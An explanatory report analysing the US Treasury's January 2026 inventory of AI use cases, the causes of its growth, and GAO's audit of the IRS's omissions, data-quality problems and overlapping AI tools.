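# The US Treasury's January 2026 AI inventory and the IRS staff cuts

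## What is the Treasury's AI inventory, and what did it report in January 2026?

The US Department of the Treasury collects taxes, pays the federal government's bills, borrows on its behalf and prints its banknotes. Its bureaus include the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which processes tax returns, collects what people and companies owe, and audits some of them, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Each year the department publishes a list of the ways its bureaus use artificial intelligence or plan to. The January 2026 edition drew attention because it was more than twice as long as the previous one and came out after a year in which the IRS had lost about a quarter of its staff.

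### What counts as a use case

The inventory counts "AI use cases". The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets the rules for every agency's inventory, defines the term in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). A use case is a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to advance its mission and deliver its programs, improve its decisions, or give the public a particular benefit. Because the inventory counts purposes, a bureau that uses one model for two unrelated jobs should report two use cases. One use case can also involve several models and datasets, as the IRS (2026) explains in the AI chapter of its staff manual.

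A use case can be modest. The first entry in the Treasury Department's *Agency Inventory of Use Cases* (2023) is a trial by the Bureau of Engraving and Printing to predict how many days an item would take to arrive after its purchase order was approved. The bureau used records of its past orders, vendors and items to build a multiple linear regression, a standard statistical formula that estimates one number from several others.

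The legal definition of AI is broader than the everyday one. Congress wrote it into the defense authorization act for 2019, and it includes, among other things, any system that learns from experience and improves when it receives data. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), an OMB memorandum usually cited as M-25-21, adds that no system is too simple to qualify, but that software that only follows rules people wrote for it does not count. In 2023 OMB told agencies to list every regression model, and in 2024 it dropped that instruction, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the IRS by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. IRS officials told the auditors that the definition of AI was a moving target.

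### Where the duty to publish comes from

President Donald Trump created the inventories in December 2020, near the end of his first term, by signing Executive Order 13960. Section 5 of the order (Federal Register, 2020) gave a council of federal chief information officers 60 days to settle the format. Each agency then had 180 days to list its current and planned uses of AI, and had to repeat the exercise every year. It had 120 days to publish each completed list. The order's main reason for openness was that the adoption of AI in government would depend on public trust. Agencies also had to use the inventories to check their AI against principles such as lawfulness, accuracy and security, and fix or retire any that fell short.

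Two years later, Congress made the duty statutory. Section 7225 of the *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) requires OMB's director to have each agency head prepare and maintain an inventory, share it with other agencies and make it public. This requirement lasts five years, so it lapses around the start of 2028 unless Congress renews it. The executive order has no end date. Both require publication only as far as is practicable and lawful, and both protect sensitive law enforcement and security information, so agencies may withhold some uses.

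The detailed rules have changed with the administration. President Joe Biden issued a broader AI order in October 2023, and OMB followed it with a memorandum on how agencies should govern their AI. Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025 and told OMB to revise its guidance. OMB issued the revised memorandum, M-25-21, on April 3, 2025, pressing agencies to adopt AI faster and remove bureaucratic obstacles. Every agency except the Department of Defense and the intelligence services must still compile an AI inventory at least once a year, send it to OMB and post a public version on its website.

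Each Treasury bureau identifies its own AI use cases and assesses their risks, and a central AI Transformation Office keeps the department-wide list, according to the Treasury Department's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025). The *Treasury AI Strategy* makes a council of bureau representatives accountable for managing that list. The IRS does not issue a separate annual list under these rules, and its public entries appear in the Treasury's.

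### What an entry must state

The 2023 list had three columns, for each use case's name, summary and production stage. For the 2025 edition, OMB drew up 23 possible fields, and the ones an agency must fill in depend on how mature and how risky the use case is.

In the three fields most useful for learning what a tool is for, the agency describes in its own words the problem it wants the AI to solve, the benefits it expects for its mission or the public, and the outputs the system produces. Other fields cover the stage of development, when a pilot or full operation began, and whether the agency built the system itself or bought it, and from which vendor. The agency must also state whether the use involves personally identifiable information that it holds, what data it used to train or evaluate the model, and which demographic variables, if any, the model takes as inputs. OMB asks for plain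 language and few acronyms.

All of this information comes from the agency's description of its own tools. The inventory has a field for "expected benefits", but none for measured results, what a tool costs, how many hours of work it saves or whether it takes over a job that an employee used to do. An agency can include such details under "expected benefits", but it does not have to.

OMB lists 20 everyday uses, including summarizing meetings, sorting email, drafting documents and generating code, that an agency may report collectively without writing up each instance. For any other use that falls within the rules, OMB tells agencies to report it if they are unsure whether they should.

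The stage of development takes one of four values:

- Pre-deployment means that the agency is still developing or acquiring the AI. At the IRS a use case reaches this stage once the unit has documented its purpose and main requirements, allocated money or other resources, and obtained approval from an accountable official.
- A pilot is a limited test.
- A deployed use case is one that the agency has authorized or is actively using in its work.
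- A retired use case appeared in the previous year's inventory, but the agency has since stopped developing or using it. The agency must show it as retired once and may then drop it.

An inventory total can therefore include tools in daily use, unfinished tools, and tools the agency has abandoned.

Another field records whether the use case is "high-impact". OMB applies this label to AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that OMB merged two Biden-era labels, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", into this one in M-25-21. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the new policies presented the single category as a way to track the uses that call for heightened diligence.

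*The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*, an article from the trade news site FedScoop, compares the old and new labels. OMB's examples still include critical infrastructure, medical devices and biometric identification, but no longer include election integrity or the imitation of a person's voice or likeness without consent. About 16 percent of the uses that agencies across the government reported in 2024 carried one of the old labels. Because the labels differ, that share is not strictly comparable with a count of high-impact uses in the 2025 lists. Agencies must answer nine more questions about a high-impact use, on matters such as testing, independent review and appeals, but only once it is fully deployed.

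### The list that disappeared in 2025

The IRS first reported its AI publicly in August 2022, with 10 use cases. By the Treasury inventory of December 2024 it had 49 public entries. Then the IRS list vanished from the Treasury's website. FedScoop's *Lack of IRS transparency on AI jeopardizes public trust, advisory panel says*, from June 2025, describes an inventory of 68 IRS use cases that had been public a little over a year earlier and was now nowhere to be found there. (The 68 belong to an older edition than the 49.)

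The panel in the headline was the Electronic Tax Administration Advisory Committee, which advises the IRS on electronic filing and related matters. It released its annual report on June 25, 2025, with 14 recommendations, ten of them to the IRS, according to the IRS's *Electronic Tax Administration Advisory Committee 2025 Annual Report includes recommendations to Congress* (2025). The committee said the IRS had taken the inventory down to "ensure IRS alignment with executive orders that remain in effect regarding AI governance".

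That reason is hard to reconcile with the orders. Executive Order 13960 was still in effect and required agencies to publish their AI inventories, and OMB had repeated the instruction in April. The IRS may have been between sets of rules. It had issued an interim AI policy in March while it waited for OMB, and GAO found that as of June it had not yet received OMB's reporting instructions for the year. This would explain a delay in producing a new list, but not why the old one had to be taken down.

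The committee objected on grounds of trust, arguing that mistrust usually comes from poor understanding and that sensational misinformation spreads easily when people lack an accurate account. With the inventory gone, the public could no longer look up how the IRS used AI to run the tax system. The committee "strongly" recommended that the IRS republish the inventory in language ordinary Americans could understand, and add a frequently updated web page on its AI policies, current AI uses, data security and data sharing with third parties. It also wanted IRS executives to take questions about AI at town-hall meetings.

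### The January 2026 edition

In June 2025, OMB sent agencies an unpublished timetable that originally gave them until November 4 to submit their inventories and until December 2 to post them. The November deadline fell during the 43-day government shutdown that began on October 1. OMB moved both deadlines, giving agencies until December 22, 2025 to submit their inventories and until January 28, 2026 to publish them. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said in December that the wait would not be "a major delay". The IRS had begun collecting updates from its units in August 2025.

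OMB later merged the agencies' submissions into one government-wide list. It has 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 use cases in 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop had earlier reported 2,133 for 2024, so the government-wide growth rate depends on which 2024 figure one uses.

The Treasury posted its inventory on its AI web page in the last week of January 2026. FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*, published that week, gives the totals that most later discussion relies on. The Treasury reported 129 use cases, up about 139 percent from 54 in its 2024 inventory. The IRS accounted for 61 of them, up 24 percent from 49 the year before. The OCC had the next highest number, with 26.

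## Where did the increase from 54 to 129 come from?

Most of the increase came from outside the IRS. The Treasury's list grew by 75 entries between December 2024 and January 2026. The IRS went from 49 entries to 61, adding 12, or 16 percent of the increase. All the other bureaus and offices together went from 5 entries to 68. The OCC had at most 5 entries in 2024 and 26 in 2026, so it added at least 21. The table gives ranges because the 5 entries in 2024 could have belonged to the OCC, to other bureaus or to a mixture.

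| Part of the Treasury | December 2024 | January 2026 | Net change | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS | 49 | 61 | +12 | 16% |
| OCC | 0 to 5 | 26 | +21 to +26 | 28% to 35% |
| All other bureaus and offices | 0 to 5 | 42 | +37 to +42 | 49% to 56% |
| Total | 54 | 129 | +75 | 100% |

The Treasury reported 75 more use cases than the previous year, and the IRS accounted for 12 of them. Without those 12, the total would still have more than doubled, from 54 to 117. The IRS's share of the list fell from 91 percent to 47 percent. FedScoop, which published these totals, wrote that the increase was "fueled in large part by the IRS", but that confuses the IRS's share of the list with its share of the growth.

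These are net figures, and the IRS's entries changed more than its gain of 12 suggests. The IRS also keeps an internal inventory, which includes sensitive and research uses it does not publish. In June 2025 that inventory held 61 uses that the IRS could have made public, and GAO found only 25 of them in the Treasury's January 2026 list. The January list also happens to have 61 IRS entries, so about 36 of them were not among the publishable uses in the June inventory. These may be uses that the IRS started or registered after June, uses it had earlier marked as sensitive or research, or retired uses, which GAO left out of its count.

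Even so, the IRS cannot have supplied most of the new entries. If all 61 of its entries were new, the other bureaus would still have contributed at least 63 new ones, because they had at most 5 old entries to carry over.

OMB lets an agency select several bureaus for one use case, and FedScoop does not explain how it counted any such entries, so its IRS total may leave some out. But for the IRS to account for half of the growth, about 26 of the 68 entries outside its total would have to be shared with it.

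### The OCC and the other bureaus

The OCC has 26 entries, and the Treasury has another 42 outside the IRS and the OCC. Those 42 must come from at least two other bureaus or offices, because the OCC had the second-highest number after the IRS. FedScoop's article is almost entirely about the IRS. It doesn't describe any of the OCC's tools, and it gives the stage of development for only some of the IRS's.

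In a notice to contractors, the OCC asked for information on services to operate and maintain generative AI tools (software that produces text or other content) that it had developed itself. The notice does not show how many of the 26 entries are tools of this kind.

The OCC's count for 2024 was low for a bank regulator. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) lists 55 use cases for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits and supervises banks, and 50 for the Federal Reserve Board. It lists 5 for all of the Treasury outside the IRS, including the OCC. Either the OCC was well behind the other two regulators or it left out things that they reported. Its 26 entries in January 2026 were still only about half of what each of them had listed a year earlier.

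Treasury bureaus other than the IRS had previously reported very few AI projects. GAO's auditors told the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the watchdog for the IRS, that 22 of the 25 projects in an earlier Treasury inventory belonged to the IRS, leaving three for the other bureaus, according to TIGTA's *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated To Ensure the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024).

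Many of the 129 entries are probably not in use yet. Across the government, most entries in the 2025 inventories were in pre-deployment or on trial, and agencies had retired roughly 9 percent, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. At the IRS, 77 of the 126 active uses in the internal inventory of June 2025 were still in development. If the Treasury's public list has a similar mix, the department may not be using twice as much AI in daily work, even though the list doubled in length.

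### New AI or new counting?

An AI inventory can grow because an agency has more AI or because it reports more of the AI it already had. OMB changed its reporting rules between the two editions, and the largest change concerned research.

In 2024, agencies could leave out research and development uses unless the AI already controlled or significantly influenced decisions about individuals, or had an approved agreement to move into the agency's operations. For 2025, OMB also required them to report research meant to develop a particular application for the agency's own use. A bureau could therefore have had to list a prototype in 2025 that it had been allowed to leave out in 2024, even if nobody had worked on it in between.

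The rules for common commercial tools also changed, but with less effect on the number of individual entries. In 2024, agencies could leave some of these products out of their inventories. In 2025 they had to declare them, but could do so on a separate list of everyday uses. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) contains only a table of everyday uses, because the commission found no AI to report individually. The table gives the product and the approximate number of users for each use. For transcribing and summarizing meetings, it lists Microsoft's Copilot and Teams, with between 1 and 100 users. A bureau can therefore give thousands of employees an AI office assistant without adding an individual entry.

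Clearer rules may have led Treasury to list other commercial tools. Officials in the IRS's Criminal Investigation unit told GAO that the unit had left some of its tools out of the IRS's internal inventory partly because OMB's 2024 requirements were unclear about such products. They found the 2025 version clearer and planned to submit seven more uses.

Retired uses do not explain the growth. The 2024 rules already had a retirement stage. The bureaus outside the IRS had only 5 entries in 2024 that they could later retire, so at least 63 of their 68 entries in January 2026 were planned, on trial or in use.

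The Treasury's change in attitude toward AI also gives some reason to think that much of this AI was new. In June 2023 its chief information officer warned employees not to send ChatGPT and similar public services any queries that might reveal sensitive information. TIGTA found that the IRS later blocked 39 AI-related websites. But in August 2025, according to GAO, the chief information officer directed all of the department's IT organizations to start building approved AI tools into their work immediately. The Treasury was also planning a common services center to speed up the bureaus' access to shared AI tools and training. According to its AI strategy, some parts of the department were further along than others.

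The growth outside the IRS probably came from both new tools and fuller reporting. The inventory is a poor guide to how much each contributed, because OMB asks for start dates only for pilots and tools in operation. Readers cannot tell whether work on a tool in pre-deployment began recently or years ago.

### The IRS's internal counts

The evidence is much better for the IRS alone, because GAO audited its AI inventory. Representatives Terri Sewell and Linda Sánchez requested the audit, which ran from April 2024 to March 2026. The auditors analyzed the IRS's public and internal inventories from 2022 to 2025, checked whether required fields were complete and dates consistent, and interviewed officials at the IRS and the Treasury. They also looked for AI that the IRS had failed to list.

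Most of GAO's statistics describe the internal inventory as of June 2025. The auditors counted the entries as the IRS had recorded them, although they found errors and gaps. This was before the IRS asked the whole agency for updates that August, so the June inventory probably misses some uses that began in 2025 and may include others the IRS had already dropped. GAO generally did not assess the list the Treasury published in January 2026.

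The table combines GAO's counts with the IRS total from the January 2026 list. A dash means GAO gives no figure for that date.

| Date | IRS entries in the public inventory | IRS internal inventory |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 10 | 10 |
| May 2023 | 9 | 57 |
| December 2023 | – | 69 |
| June 2024 | – | 84 |
| December 2024 | 49 | 107 |
| June 2025 | – | 126 |
| January 2026 | 61 | – |

GAO's 126 and the Treasury's 129 are different counts. GAO's figure covers active uses at the IRS alone, including 65 that the IRS had marked as sensitive or as exempt research. The Treasury's figure, from seven months later, covers public entries from the whole department, and only 61 of them are the IRS's.

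GAO gives four reasons for the changes in the IRS's counts. One is that the IRS did start using more AI. It began 84 of the 126 uses between June 2022 and June 2025, including 45 in 2024. IRS officials linked this to AI becoming mature enough for general use and more available to federal agencies. Only 8 of the 126 began in 2025, so nearly all the uses in that inventory predate the year of the staff cuts. That figure is probably too low, because the IRS had not yet asked its units for new entries.

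The count also rose because the IRS was slow to list AI it already had. It had begun 43 uses before August 2022, when it first reported an inventory, but did not add them to the internal list until 2023 or later. Another 27 went on the list several months after work on them began, and 11 took a year or more. In November 2022, for instance, the IRS started work on a tool to identify users of its systems who might be insider threats, but did not add it to the inventory until June 2025. Officials blamed some of the delays on changing requirements and on the time it took to explain them within the agency.

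This lag makes the growth look much steeper than it was. If the IRS had listed those 43 older uses from the start, its first inventory would have had about 53 entries. The count would then have slightly more than doubled to 126, rather than increasing twelvefold as recorded. Late listing continued into 2025. The internal count rose by 19 between December 2024 and June 2025, but only 8 of the uses on the June list had begun in 2025, so at least 11 of the additions must have been older projects.

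Some changes reduced the count. The IRS abandoned projects and removed entries that it decided did not involve AI. In June 2025 it listed nine uses as permanently retired and 14 as paused. GAO thought these numbers might be too low, given the upheaval at the agency that year.

TIGTA had already found that the AI label could be unreliable. In July 2023 the IRS's Research, Applied Analytics and Statistics unit (RAAS), which builds many of the agency's AI models, gave TIGTA a list of 33 AI projects. RAAS had taken them from a spreadsheet of 356 data analytics projects by filtering on what each project's owner had entered. TIGTA determined that 16 of the 33 were not AI projects. The list was also far shorter than the internal inventory from two months earlier, which GAO reports had 57 entries.

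GAO's remaining reason is that federal rules changed. For example, OMB briefly instructed agencies to list every regression model. According to TIGTA, OMB also stopped counting robotic process automation (software that carries out repetitive, high-volume tasks) as AI in 2024.

TIGTA's account also helps clarify the baseline. If the 68 IRS uses that FedScoop mentioned in June 2025 had been public, the public count would have dropped to 49 by December 2024, and the count of 61 in January 2026 would be only a partial recovery.

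But 68 is the number of projects the IRS reported to the Treasury on December 30, 2023 and shared with TIGTA the following February. It almost matches GAO's figure of 69 for the internal inventory that month, and GAO records no public edition between May 2023 and December 2024. TIGTA did publish details of all 68 projects in an appendix to its own report in November 2024. FedScoop therefore seems to have mistaken an internal count for a public one, and 49 remains the right baseline for the January 2026 list.

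### How the Treasury compares with other agencies

Government Executive reported that the government-wide total of about 3,600 use cases was up 105 percent, while FedScoop reported a rise of nearly 70 percent, because they started from different 2024 totals. Government Executive used 1,757, the total from OMB's first release of the 2024 data on December 17, 2024, which covered 37 agencies, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (2024). By January 23, 2025, OMB had submissions from 41 agencies and a total of 2,133. The lower growth rate is better because this later total is more complete.

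NASA accounts for more than a quarter of that growth, having gone from 18 use cases to 425. Its spokeswoman, Jennifer Dooren, told FedScoop that the jump came from more comprehensive reporting, after changes in the requirements and feedback on the 2024 submissions, and not from a major change in NASA's strategy or actual use of AI. In particular, NASA now included research and development uses that it had not reported before. The Department of Energy, which also does a great deal of research, rose from 79 to 340. It had also enlarged its inventory in 2023, and at the time attributed that increase to clarification of what counted as research and development.

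FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who had analyzed the 2025 data, whether the government-wide increase came from better reporting or from new uses. "It's probably both and also NASA," she said. Without NASA, the total would have risen by about 51 percent.

The Treasury's 139 percent increase is well above that, and NASA's example shows that an agency can multiply its entries without using much more AI. The Treasury has not explained its increase in a comparable way. It did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment before the article on its inventory came out.

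## What does the public list leave out or get wrong?

The Treasury's January 2026 list has individual entries for only 25 of the 61 AI uses that the IRS could have published from its June 2025 internal inventory. IRS officials told GAO that some of the other 36 were missing because the people in charge of them had asked to keep them off the list, or because the Treasury had withheld them. The IRS did not have to publish the remaining 65 active uses in that inventory. It had marked 46 as sensitive, 10 as exempt research and 9 as both.

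### What agencies may withhold

OMB allows an agency to withhold a use case only if publishing it would conflict with the law or government-wide policy, for instance because the Freedom of Information Act exempts the information from disclosure. An agency may not withhold a tool just because the public never deals with it, or to avoid embarrassment or conceal inefficiency, administrative error or a violation of the law. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must leave those out and publish the rest.

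Under these rules, a request from the official in charge of a tool isn't enough to withhold its entry. The officials may have had valid grounds, but GAO does not report their reasons, so it is unclear whether all the entries qualified to be withheld.

The IRS's February 2026 AI policy makes it fairly easy to withhold an entire entry. Project teams are supposed to leave out sensitive names and details if they can describe the tool accurately without them. If nobody could understand the use case without them, the IRS tells the team to mark the whole use case as withheld and label the sensitive parts.

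The public list probably understates how much of the IRS's AI is used for enforcement, because the IRS may mark an entry as sensitive and withhold it if it contains details of how the agency enforces the law. FedScoop searched the January list for "collections" and "enforcement" and found no results, whereas the internal inventory of June 2025 had 43 uses for tax compliance and fraud detection. But the search could have missed relevant entries, since one about choosing tax returns to audit might contain neither word.

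Some of the missing information is public elsewhere. In a supplement to its March 2026 audit, GAO published details of 57 IRS AI uses that it considered fit for release from the June 2025 inventory. At least 32 of them had no individual entry in the Treasury's January list.

### Tools the IRS had not listed at all

AI uses withheld from the public list still appear in the internal inventory, where IRS reviewers can find them. GAO also found AI that the IRS had not recorded in that inventory.

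One example was the identity check that people must pass to use certain IRS services online. The IRS buys it from a single private company, ID.me, which usually asks for a selfie and a document such as a driver's license. GAO's *Taxpayer Identity Verification* (2025) reports that people used the services behind this check more than 150 million times between 2021 and 2024. ID.me acknowledges that the process involves AI, but IRS officials told GAO they had not known this.

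The IRS added two ID.me entries to its internal inventory in September 2025. By June 2026 it had also made a preliminary decision on whether they were high-impact and assigned an official to be responsible for them, and GAO closed its recommendation as implemented.

The other example came from the IRS's Criminal Investigation unit, which had several contractor-supplied AI tools that gather information online to help build criminal cases. As of June 2025, the inventory listed none of them. The unit's officials, who had complained that OMB's rules were unclear, said they might also have left tools out because listing them would have revealed too much to people outside law enforcement. GAO suggested that the IRS describe such tools in general terms in the main inventory and keep the details in a separate one.

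The omissions matter because the IRS relies on the inventory to decide which tools need extra safeguards. OMB presumes that several law enforcement uses of AI are high-impact, including monitoring social media and identifying criminal suspects. If a tool is not in the inventory, the officials who oversee AI may never check whether it is high-impact.

GAO traced the gaps partly to poor instructions. The IRS's 2025 policy required staff to list all unclassified AI, with few exceptions, but did not say explicitly that this included contracted tools and tools used in law enforcement. The agency's requests for new entries and its presentations to staff did not mention them either. Officials responsible for the missing tools knew that the IRS had an AI oversight process but did not realize that it covered AI obtained through contracts.

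The IRS had also not reviewed all of its existing contracts for AI, and a procurement official told GAO that thousands of contracting documents remained unexamined. This was a large gap, because about 80 percent of the uses already in the inventory in June 2025 involved a commercial product or contractors.

Procurement officials warned that a keyword search of contracts could miss a lot of AI, because contracts usually describe the result the IRS wants, not the technology the vendor will use. An official who had tried such searches still thought they were feasible. The procurement office had run some using terms from OMB's guidance but had not asked the AI governance team to suggest other terms. GAO noted that in 2025 the IRS had begun using contract-management software whose inventory entry included an AI feature for searching the full text of contracts. As of May 2025, the procurement office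 had no plans to use it to look for AI in contracts.

Some AI will stay off the list even if the IRS follows every rule. Under its 2026 policy, staff must not record AI that a contractor chooses to use on agency work if the IRS neither asked for it nor needed it to meet its requirements.

### Errors and blank fields

GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 entries in the June 2025 inventory. It checked for some of these problems in inactive entries as well as active ones, so the 62 do not necessarily amount to half of the 126 active uses. The main problems were:

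- More than 25 percent of use cases had no stated benefit to the agency. OMB's 2024 form had a single field for purpose and benefits, and IRS officials expected the separate benefits field in the 2025 form to fix this.
- Nearly 10 percent lacked either a status, such as active or paused, or a life-cycle stage, such as in development or in operation.
- At least 10 percent did not name every IRS unit involved.

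Blank or wrong fields in the inventory can disrupt oversight. In fall 2024 the IRS was using the inventory's deployment dates to schedule reviews of its AI before an OMB deadline, but some of the dates were wrong. The IRS corrected them after GAO pointed out the errors.

The IRS checked entries for quality in 2024 but suspended those reviews in early 2025 after its AI governance team lost staff. By May the team was accepting entries that gave only a tool's name, its contacts and the unit responsible. Officials said they would rather have a partial entry than none. This is a reasonable choice for a short-staffed team trying to find out what AI exists, but readers can learn little from such entries about what a tool does.

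GAO did not check whether these errors carried over into the January 2026 list. The IRS had asked its units for updates in August 2025 and said it took steps to complete the key fields, so the published entries may be better. GAO also judged the internal inventories reliable enough to describe the IRS's use of AI in general. Even so, the Treasury Department's claim in its compliance plan that its inventory was "comprehensive and regularly audited" was too strong, at least for the IRS's part.

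A later TIGTA audit found a similar weakness in the records behind the entries. Bracken (2026) reported in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* that the IRS had no documents showing how it had tested data quality for four of five high-impact uses. RAAS managers said their staff had done the checks but had not prioritized documenting or standardizing them. The IRS agreed to adopt standard procedures and said it had already done so.

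### When one entry holds several uses

The number of entries also depends on how the IRS separates one use case from another. GAO objected that two entries should have been split.

The first was for an AI system that helps choose tax returns for audit. The IRS built it to select returns for research, and two other units later adopted it to pick returns that seemed likely to break the rules. The IRS listed all three uses in one entry. It replied that the uses had a similar goal and so did not count as separate scenarios. GAO wanted separate entries because the three uses affect different groups of taxpayers, and each could have its own risks, start date and high-impact status.

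The second entry combined two tools for programmers, one that translates code between programming languages and a chatbot that answers questions about the code. The project team confirmed that the tools run independently. The IRS's governance officials argued that the tools were one "use case scenario" because programmers use both in the same workflow, and that the definition of a use case allows for several models.

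The IRS has a decent argument about the programming tools, since OMB defines a use case as a "specific scenario". Its argument about audit selection is weaker. OMB tells agencies to streamline approval when use cases are closely related and carry similar risks, which implies such uses can still be separate use cases. Combining them also makes it harder to see that a system built for research now influences which taxpayers the IRS audits.

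### When several entries do similar work

GAO found the opposite problem too. Different IRS units had bought or built AI for similar jobs, and each tool had its own entry:

| Job | Similar entries in June 2025 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting data from paper tax forms | At least 6, across five units | The IRS had retired 2 by August 2025 |
| Modernizing old computer code | 2, from different vendors | The IRS had retired both by September 2025 |
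| Finding possible audit issues on the same tax form | 2, in different units | GAO reports no retirement |

The four retirements do not show that the IRS was removing duplicate tools. The Treasury's chief information officer told GAO in May 2025 that the IRS had paused its technology modernization projects to reassess them, and the IRS retired the two tools for paper forms as a result. He also wanted the IRS to adopt a new commercial tool for old code, but had not asked the IRS's AI governance team whether the agency already had something similar.

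Some overlap can be useful, such as when an agency wants to compare vendors before committing to one. But officials behind one of the two tools for the same tax form told GAO they might have saved time and money if they had known about the other unit's work sooner. IRS policy did not require units to check the inventory before starting a project. The central reviews that the IRS ran under its 2024 policy, until it suspended them in March 2025, did not include a check for similar tools either.

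A reader of the inventory could easily miss this overlap because the six entries for paper forms were spread across all three of the IRS's categories. Four were under operational efficiency, one was under taxpayer services, and one was under tax compliance and fraud detection.

### What the IRS agreed to change

Five of GAO's eight recommendations, numbers 2 to 6, deal with these problems. The IRS agreed with all of them in a letter dated February 25, 2026, which GAO printed at the end of its report.

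| GAO's recommendation | The IRS's reply |
|---|---|
| 2. Set up a full quality check for inventory entries | It will update its review checklist and review entries at least once a year |
| 3. Complete the internal guidance on filling in entries | It will explain when to report uses separately and when to combine them |
| 4. Make clear to staff that contracted and law enforcement AI must be listed | It has clarified its policies and communications |
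| 5. Identify existing contracts that involve AI and notify the people responsible | It has searched its contracts and found 11 |
| 6. Get units to coordinate and avoid needless overlap | It will share inventory information more widely and look for duplication before projects begin |

The IRS has made the clearest progress on the fourth. Its February 2026 policy explicitly covers AI that third parties develop or buy for the agency, and outside services that staff use for work. A unit with tools too sensitive for the main inventory must record them in a separate database and tell the IRS's chief data and analytics officer how many it holds. GAO welcomed the policy and narrowed its recommendation to how the IRS communicates the rules to staff.

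The contract search is much less convincing. The IRS searched its descriptions of what it was buying for "AI" or "artificial intelligence", so it could find only contracts whose descriptions used those words. The search found 11 contracts, which seems far too few for an agency that had already listed about 100 uses involving contractors or commercial products, even if some contracts support several uses. The IRS said it had no other software that could find more, but it did not address GAO's point about full-text searches or say whether it had notified the people responsible for the 11 contracts.

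The IRS has promised to do more about overlapping projects than its written policy requires. According to GAO, the February 2026 version of the policy still had no process for identifying similar projects.

In spring 2026, GAO listed all five recommendations as open. It planned to update their status once the IRS sent a progress letter, which GAO expected in the fall.

### Proposals for a better public list

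The National Taxpayers Union Foundation, the research arm of a group that campaigns for lower taxes, viewed the inventory more favorably. Its paper *Keeping Humans in the Loop* calls the inventory "a welcome step toward transparency" and an example for other agencies. But the foundation asks for more frequent updates, proposing that the Treasury either republish the list at regular intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, or repost it after every change with a public edit history. It also wants a clearer account of how officials decide which uses to include and which to label high-impact.

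OMB encourages agencies to update their public inventories throughout the year but requires a full new edition only annually, which is slow for an agency whose use of AI is growing quickly. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the IRS had "hundreds of uses" for AI by late September 2026. These may not all be use cases in OMB's sense, but the figure suggests that GAO's count of 126 is out of date.

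An edit history would help readers see when the Treasury added, changed or removed an entry, but not how many uses it had withheld. The department could publish that number without revealing anything about the tools. OMB already requires a similar count of withheld uses that an agency has excused from one or more of the safeguards for high-impact AI, but its inventory guidance does not require a count of all withheld uses.

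## What do the IRS's AI tools do?

The IRS uses AI to run its offices and computer systems, to find tax returns that may be wrong or fraudulent, and to answer taxpayers' questions. The counts below come from GAO's analysis of the internal inventory of June 2025, because the public inventory leaves out too many tools to show how the IRS's AI is divided among these jobs.

### Three categories

The official responsible for each AI use case assigns it to one of three categories. In June 2025 the internal inventory divided as follows:

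| Category | AI use cases | In operation | Share in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational efficiency | 59 | 14 | 24% |
| Tax compliance and fraud detection | 43 | 18 | 42% |
| Taxpayer services | 24 | 17 | 71% |
| Total | 126 | 49 | 39% |

Operational efficiency was the largest category of AI uses and also the least finished. The IRS had only three such uses in 2017. It had 23 by 2023 and 59 by 2025, after the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave it extra money, so many of these projects were new.

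As a group, the taxpayer services were even newer. The IRS began the first in 2021, yet most were running by June 2025. One likely reason is that more than half are automated phone and chat assistants, so the IRS could reuse much of its earlier work for each new one.

In the other two categories, 70 uses were not yet in operation. Of these, 13 had reached the last stage before operation, 40 were in acquisition or development, and 17 had only just received approval and resources.

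The categories are rough because the official can choose only one for each use, and the IRS's chief data and analytics officer told GAO that many uses could fit more than one. For example, a tool that speeds up the selection of returns for audit could count as operational efficiency or tax compliance.

### Tools for the IRS's own work

GAO sorted the 59 efficiency uses by the kind of work they support:

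| Kind of work | In development | In operation |
|---|---|---|
| Automating office tasks | 15 | 3 |
| Answering employees' questions | 6 | 3 |
| Analyzing data for planning and decisions | 6 | 3 |
| Protecting computer systems | 5 | 3 |
| Modernizing old software | 6 | 1 |
| Extracting data from paper forms | 4 | 0 |
| Prioritizing work | 3 | 1 |

The office tools include commercial products, such as the meeting summaries in Microsoft Teams, and software for transcription, translation and reviewing long documents. IRS procurement staff have a tool that helps them check contract records against policy and transparency requirements. Another unit was developing a tool to identify qualified job applicants from their resumes.

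Some of the tools read scanned paper tax forms. They find the boxes on each form and convert the print or handwriting in them into text and numbers that other IRS systems can process. Without these tools, an employee has to type in the figures. The IRS expects to save money on transcription and storage. A misread digit can change a tax bill, so an employee still needs to check any value the software cannot read reliably.

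**Old code.** Some IRS systems run on very old software. The Business Master File, which holds business taxpayers' accounts, uses a 60-year-old coding language. The IRS's modernization tools describe what the old code does and draft a replacement in a modern language. Programmers then have to make sure the new program gives the same results as the old one. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation (NTU) describes one such project, which used tools from IBM, Amazon and Meta.

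The description in the middle of this process is useful because experts can check it before anyone relies on the new code. *Legacy IT Modernization with AI* (2025), from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, describes a general method of this kind. The researchers split an old program into parts and have a language model write comments, summaries, diagrams and software requirements for them. They evaluate the results using expert review, the model's own assessment and conventional software metrics, and use those evaluations to guide further attempts. Producing modern code from the descriptions was still a goal for 2025.

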